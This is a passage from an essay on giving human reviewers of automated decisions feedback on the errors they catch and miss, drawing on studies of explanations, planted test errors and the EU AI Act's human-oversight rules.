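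A report on her own work would read: "You caught 12 of the 20 unsafe prescriptions, missed 8 and stopped 15 safe ones." She would learn that 4 in 10 unsafe prescriptions get past her, which she can't work out from the 98%. This would probably encourage her to check more, though it could also just change how readily she reverses decisions. She might catch 15 unsafe prescriptions either way, but stop 45 safe ones if she only became quicker to reverse, and still just 15 if she examined each prescription more carefully. The report therefore has to include wrong reversals as well as catches.

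She would need a reference point, as Zara's managers did, to know whether 12 out of 20 is good. She would also learn more from seeing the 8 prescriptions she missed than from the score.

An impact figure in the same form as the invented doctor's would be less useful: "Your review corrected 12 decisions and spoiled 15, a net loss of 3." She could most easily improve that score by approving everything, which would raise it to 0 but let all 20 unsafe prescriptions through. This is because the figure gives a delayed prescription the same weight as a dangerous one. Leaving aside the time it takes, her review is worthwhile if catching an unsafe prescription does more than 15 / 12 = 1.25 times as much good as stopping a safe one does harm. If it does 20 times as much, the net benefit of her review is 12 × 20 − 15 = 225, equivalent to avoiding 225 delayed prescriptions.

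Misses are also the hardest part of the report to produce. When the pharmacist stops a prescription, the doctor who wrote it will soon say whether it was safe. The 8 misses are among the 973 prescriptions she approved, and nobody has a reason to look at those again. A hospital that reported only what was easy to find out would tell her that 15 of her 27 reversals were wrong, and she would probably reverse fewer. Rechecking a random 100 of the approved prescriptions would help, but about 42% of the time the sample would contain none of the 8 misses.

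### When added information replaces checking

Impact feedback is extra information, and people have limited attention. Two studies from 2026 suggest that extra information about an output can distract reviewers from what they are supposed to check, or make a wrong output more convincing. Both studies tested explanations rather than impact feedback.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each person judged six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Acceptance was about the same with explanations (an average of 4.50 out of 6) as without (4.44), but the explanations changed where people looked.

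| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average time on the suggestions | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Average time on the shift plan | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |

The researchers conclude that people read the explanations instead of checking for themselves. They think people treated an explanation as reassurance, without weighing its contents.

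The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Explanations add text to the screen, so the plan's share of viewing time would fall even if people studied the plan for as long as before. A rough calculation from the average times suggests the extra reading alone could account for about two-thirds of the fall in share. The drop in viewing time from 124 to 104 seconds would be better evidence that people checked the plan less, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times. They also don't report whether the suggestions were good, so it is unclear whether less time on the plan led to more mistakes.

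One version of the same prototype came closer to giving feedback by letting planners press a button to compare the previous month's forecasts of staffing needs with what had happened. This addition did not significantly change their trust or confidence. Planners always saw this version last, after two other versions of the forecast, and the comparison showed the system's accuracy, not its effect on anyone's plans.

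The second study measured accuracy, so it concerns reliance. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's use of AI in diagnosing skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 images were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a large language model.

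| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, the explanations did more harm than showing the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

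The last column shows average impact, which ranks the four displays in the opposite order from how well they help a reviewer catch errors. Written explanations have the highest average because the AI was usually right, but they hurt performance most when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed. An employer who chose a display by average impact would therefore pick the one that most weakened error detection. The average would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If the AI were right 98% of the time and the effects stayed the same, the overall gain would be about 12.7 points with written explanations and 8.1 with the prediction alone.

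In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations. According to Columbia DBMI, their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if it gave a convincing explanation.

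This is reassuring, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without advice, so bad advice couldn't have lowered their accuracy by 21 points. The two tasks were also too different for a direct comparison between physicians and lay people. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. The students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection.

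*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among 257 medical students in China who chose drugs for written cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Explaining wrong advice did more harm when the AI gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, than when it gave a single recommendation (6.6 points versus 3.1 points).

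The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the AI's answer. In each experiment, Xu and colleagues had half of the participants give their own answer first and showed the rest the AI's answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they saw its answer first. Reviewers normally see the output first, so they are probably more easily misled by wrong outputs than the physicians' overall result suggests.

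### Planting known errors

An employer can solve the problem of missing answers by adding errors it already knows about. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners see a message when they find a projected threat, when they miss one, and when they raise an alarm on a bag without one. Without the system, they would get almost no feedback on detection, because real threats are rare.

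This feedback covers the reviewer's own detection rather than impact, but it shows what the reviewer caught and missed, which a useful report to a reviewer would need to include.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets improve the detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched screens of 12 shapes for a letter T among L-shaped distractors. A T appeared on 10% of the 250 ordinary screens, and students got no feedback on those. In one block, the researchers added 50 screens with feedback. Some students saw these extra screens together in the middle, and half of the screens contained a T. For the other students, the extra screens all contained a T and appeared at random among the ordinary ones. After each answer on an extra screen, the software circled the T if there was one.

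Students found significantly more of the real targets when the block included these extra screens, and the two arrangements worked about equally well. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout and did not change significantly. Students therefore seem to have become better at telling targets from distractors, since reporting a T more readily would also have raised false alarms.

The experiment also measured search time, which is a rough indicator of engagement. Students spent about 3.0 seconds on a screen before correctly deciding that it had no T, compared with 2.8 seconds in the block without extra screens. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets made students look more at shapes that resembled those targets but didn't increase the number of shapes they inspected, so longer searches may not mean more checking.

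Planting one kind of error may do little to help people find other kinds. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Similarly, planting wrong doses might help a hospital pharmacist spot wrong doses but not dangerous drug combinations. An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described by Becker and colleagues, is a little more encouraging. People searching for guns and knives improved even though the planted weapons were different from the real targets, but the planted and real weapons probably looked alike.

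Feedback may not be the main reason planted targets work. Becker and colleagues' final experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary, and they concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common. With 50 planted targets, a student who started with a 10% chance of seeing a T saw one on 25% of screens (75 out of 300). If this is right, sending the pharmacist a monthly report of her catches and misses might help her less than planting the errors does.

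Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have often failed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which software showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but their searches did not become more complete. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, perhaps because they felt accountable, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

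Students looking for letters differ greatly from professionals reviewing a system's decisions. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, so the problem does occur at work, though there is less evidence that this remedy helps there. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted cases could help in mammography. A hospital would add scans with known cancers to a radiologist's workload and tell her the answer after each one. Unlike a projected image of a bomb, a planted prescription or scan could cause harm if it entered the real system, so the software would have to remove it whatever the reviewer decided.

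### Arguments over giving reviewers their own figures

The best argument for feedback is that reviewers otherwise can't tell how many errors they catch. If the pharmacist believes she catches nearly all of them, learning that she catches 60% could change how much time she spends on each prescription. The argument is weakest in assuming that reviewers will act on what they learn, which Sieck and Arkes's participants didn't do after outcome feedback.

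Feedback might also help people stay alert through long runs of correct outputs. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* argues that frequent feedback from projected threats could improve airport screeners' detection, because performance feedback is an important part of motivation at work. This is a reasonable inference from research on other jobs. However, in Becker and colleagues' last experiment, expecting more targets seemed to matter more than feedback, which somewhat weakens the explanation.

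A high detection rate could make a reviewer complacent. If the pharmacist learns that she caught 19 of 20 unsafe prescriptions, she may decide she can work faster, much as some of the Ontario doctors relaxed near their benchmark. Her employer can reduce this risk by continuing to plant errors, so that a drop in detection soon shows up in her figures. Praising the system's accuracy is harder to justify, because it gives her a reason to check less without helping her notice when she is checking too little.

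Reviewers could also game the figures, especially if managers see them. The pharmacist can catch all 20 unsafe prescriptions by stopping all 1,000, or avoid any wrong reversals by stopping none. Reporting both numbers makes either trick obvious, and weighting the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do removes the reward for approving everything. If planted errors look artificial, a reviewer can learn to recognise them instead of learning to find real errors, which is one reason the realism of projected threats matters.

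Noise is the most serious objection to personal figures. The pharmacist's detection rate of 60% comes from 20 unsafe prescriptions, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%. Her net loss of 3 has an interval from about −13 to 7. Both figures are too imprecise to show whether she has improved since last month. With 50 planted errors, the interval for a 60% detection rate would narrow only to about 46% to 74%.

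This matters most when a poor figure has consequences. Becker and colleagues describe a rule under which airport screeners must take remedial training if their monthly detection rate falls below a set standard. Suppose a screener detects 80% of projected threats on average, sees 20 a month and has to detect at least 70%. She would fail by chance in about 9% of months, and would have about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in a year. Her figure would probably recover after the training even if the training had no effect, and people would credit the training for the improvement.

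Employers can pool several months of data, but the reviewer then gets her feedback later, or they can report a figure for the whole team, but she then learns less about her own work. Showing her each planted error right after she misses it avoids much of this problem. A single miss is weak evidence of her detection rate, but she can still learn from it what an unsafe prescription looks like.

### What Article 14 requires

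Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and in medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override that output and stop the system.

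Awareness is a lower requirement than catching errors. The article doesn't mention measuring how many errors a reviewer catches or telling her the result. A provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen warning, but a pharmacist who misses 4 unsafe prescriptions in 10 won't learn that from reading about automation bias. Testing her with planted errors and reporting which ones she caught, which she missed and which correct outputs she wrongly reversed would give her more specific evidence.

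The requirements do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment (available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
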